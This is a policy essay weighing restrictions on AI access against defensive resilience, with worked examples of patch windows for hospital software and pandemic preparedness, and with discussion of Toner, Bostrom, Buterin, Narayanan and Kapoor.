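Cybersecurity also offers some support for the claim that open tools help defenders. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Companies used them on their own products and fixed the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping websites. They also acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They blame these poor defences partly on the American government, which finds it easier to issue an order to a few AI companies than to pass laws, fund repairs and coordinate many agencies.

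Building resilience may take too long if AI improves very quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits irrelevant. If so, defenders would have little time to prepare for each new threat. But restrictions that take years to negotiate would also come too late. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for a short pause before release more than the case for a large new treaty.

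### Five months without protection

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Suppose a frontier model can break into a type of hospital software, an open-weight model can do the same four months later, and hospitals need nine months to install the fixes. The last hospitals are then exposed for five months. Delaying the open-weight model's release by five months would close the gap, as would installing the fixes within four months, and a combination of smaller changes could too.

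Even a partial improvement can help a lot, because hospitals do not all finish on the same day. Suppose 900 hospitals start as soon as the frontier model has the ability, and finish at a steady rate. The last column adds up how long each hospital is exposed, so ten hospitals exposed for two months count as 20 hospital-months.

| | Open model arrives | Last repair | Exposure in hospital-months |
|---|---|---|---|
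| No change | Month 4 | Month 9 | 1,250 |
| Model released three months later | Month 7 | Month 9 | 200 |
| Repairs finished three months sooner | Month 4 | Month 6 | 300 |
| Both changes | Month 7 | Month 6 | 0 |
| Model released three months later, but hospitals also start three months later | Month 7 | Month 12 | 1,250 |

In this example, a three-month delay removes 84% of the exposure. Kapoor and Narayanan may therefore be too quick to treat a gain of a few months as minor, since that can be enough time to do most of the software repairs. The last row shows that the delay doesn't help the hospitals if a government also keeps the model secret from the people who need to prepare.

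Forecasting can lengthen the buffer without slowing the spread of an ability. If testers had predicted the ability five months before it appeared, and hospitals had started repairs then, they would have finished by the time the open model arrived. Toner recommends better forecasts along with what she calls limited, targeted efforts to slow the spread.

The example leaves out several problems. Some attackers will get past the hosted model's safeguards before the open model appears. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, as GLM-5.3 demonstrated with Firefox. And Toner warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

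The two camps may disagree less than they appear to. When Toner questions supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two, protection against theft, and time for defenders to prepare. She doesn't object to these aims, only to controls meant to last indefinitely, and she reads the strategy from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as proposing such controls.

### Why biology needs more time

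Defences against disease take much longer to put in place than software fixes. Suppose a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus becomes public after four months, and a country needs five years to fit air filters and build vaccine factories. The country would be exposed for 56 months, and delaying the model's release by three months would cut that only to 53.

If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% in each year of exposure, the delay would reduce the total risk from 4.6% to 4.3%. Finishing the work in half the time would reduce it to 2.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a delay that would protect most hospitals from hackers would do little against a pandemic.

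Governments would have to keep the capability from spreading for the full five years, and Toner thinks such a lasting restriction would fail. Restriction would therefore be most valuable in biology, but it would also have to last longest there. Narrow restrictions, such as screening DNA orders or leaving dangerous virology out of a model's training data, have the best chance of lasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same defences work with or without AI. They are right about the defences, but governments need them sooner if AI increases the number of people who can make a weapon.

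Governments may already be late in strengthening defences. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If she was right, a five-year defence programme that started when the buffer did would not finish until 2030.

Imperfect defences can stop an outbreak together even if none of them could alone. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a city in 2042 with good air filters, where people wear masks when a pocket device detects a virus in the air and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters that halved this number to 1.5 would slow the outbreak, but it would still grow. If 60% of people also took enough care to infect nobody, the number would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out. Without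 the filters, the same care would only reduce the number to 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing.

### What countries could share

Strengthening defences depends less on agreement between governments than restricting access does. A hospital that patches its software is safer even if no other hospital does the same, so a country can start without waiting for its neighbours. Infectious disease is the main exception, because an outbreak that one country fails to contain can spread to the others.

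Countries could still achieve much more together, starting with security patches. If a company patches its customers' systems in rich countries first, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and exploit it against everyone still waiting. A fairer and safer rule would be to offer each patch everywhere on the same day and provide technicians for hospitals that can't install it themselves.

Defenders abroad also need early access to the most capable models. In the hospital example, if the open model still arrived in month 4 but a country's hospitals started three months late, their exposure would rise from 1,250 hospital-months to 3,200. American restrictions on foreign users could cause such a delay. A government that doesn't want to give every foreign hospital an account could give one to a regional centre, which would test hospital systems in several countries and send each hospital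 its results.

For disease surveillance, governments already have the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO). It requires countries to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak is 128 times smaller when found three weeks earlier.

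But countries can suffer for reporting outbreaks promptly. After South Africa announced the omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. A fund that compensated countries for losses from such bans would make honest reporting less costly. Cooperation through the WHO also became harder in January 2025, when the United States announced it would leave.

More regions need their own vaccine factories. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, while many rich countries were giving third doses. Governments tend to keep scarce vaccines for their own people, so a contract with a foreign factory is a weak guarantee of supply in an emergency. Regional factories would need regular orders for ordinary vaccines to keep staff and machines ready between pandemics.

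Many countries would need help to use any of this. A country with no cybersecurity agency, for example, would need trained staff before it could act on a warning about its power grid. In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian points out that even a small group with AI could cause great disruption in a country with weak institutions, and that the effects could cross borders. He suggests learning from public health, where laboratories, companies and governments share warnings through professional networks, although he doesn't think AI policy can simply copy them.

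Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests using liability to improve defences. If an AI system hacked equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner would have to pay. This would give a large power company a strong reason to fix its systems, but a poor rural hospital might go bankrupt, so governments would need to pay to fix its systems first.

### Bostrom's remedies

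Resilience measures such as backups and vaccines would not be enough if one person could kill billions before anyone responded. Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, which requires knowing what they are doing. Global governance would ensure that every country did this.

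Bostrom also considers restricting technological development and changing the range of human motives, according to The Next Web (2019). In his most extreme illustration of preventive policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads encrypted video and sound. Software checks the feed for signs that the wearer is making a weapon, and officers respond to alarms.

Critics often treat Bostrom's "freedom tag", a wearable surveillance device, as a proposal. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, replies that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. No current AI model is known to give anyone the ability to do that.

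Such a system would face practical problems even if the people running it were honest. If the software wrongly flagged each of the world's eight billion people only once every ten years, officers would have to check about 2.2 million false alarms a day. A skilled attacker might also work out which behaviour the software does not flag.

### Who watches the watchers?

Surveillance that lets a government detect anyone preparing a weapon would also let it detect anyone planning a protest. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected in Vox that universal surveillance would not stop states from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising legitimate conduct. In some countries, it would make persecution easier.

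The authorities who control access to AI might cause a disaster themselves. Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk, and says that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from AI safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. The 2001 anthrax letters raise a similar worry about misuse by insiders, if the FBI was right that a US Army biodefence researcher sent them.

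Strict control would concentrate power in companies as well. If only a few were allowed to build advanced models, they would face less competition, and outside researchers would find it harder to check their safety claims. The governments that license those companies could also decide which foreigners get access, as the United States did when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Poorer countries would have little say in those decisions. Qi wants limits that are proportionate to the risk and aimed at clearly defined dangerous uses, along with help to build institutions. By that standard, a rule against giving instructions for making pathogens is easy to defend, but a ban on all capable open-weight models is much harder to justify. A government that supports such a ban should be willing to pay for an alternative, such as reliable access to hosted models.

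### Would a body that could stop everyone be a danger?

A body strong enough to stop every malicious actor would be dangerous. It would need to monitor every home and laboratory and overrule any government that refused to act, and no outside power could easily correct it if its leaders became corrupt or made a serious mistake. The economist Hanson warns against relying too heavily on governance. He worries that a stronger global authority could be a single point of failure and would reduce the competition between political systems that lets countries learn from each other's errors.

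Bostrom replies that the alternative could be worse. He says the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the chance that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, total surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 80% to 20%, but that building the system carries a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the devastation. If the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, surveillance removes 30 percentage points of risk and adds 10. If it has a 10% chance, surveillance removes only 6 and still adds 10. The risk removed equals the risk added when the chance is about 17%.

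Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this as a basis for policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from. They add that a free society should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This is a powerful objection to building such a system now. It would be less convincing if tests showed that an ordinary person could use a public model to make a pandemic virus.

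Another reply is to limit what the body can do. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties agree and that shows officials no more information than they need. Buterin describes a way to pause AI worldwide in a crisis involving superintelligence. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour one country or company.

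That design prevents favouritism but lets any one of the three bodies halt most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. It would also do nothing to stop a lone attacker who uses consumer hardware, which it exempts. Monitoring that hardware would require the more intrusive system that Buterin wants to avoid.

Much of the danger of restricting access comes from trying to stop every attacker. Governments can check that developers test their models and that DNA suppliers screen orders by inspecting hundreds or thousands of companies, but they would have to watch billions of people to find the last few who could still do harm. An international body could have authority over the companies but not over private individuals, leaving suspects to national police who need a court's permission to search a home. Some attackers would get past these controls, so governments would still need air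 filters, vaccines and software repairs.
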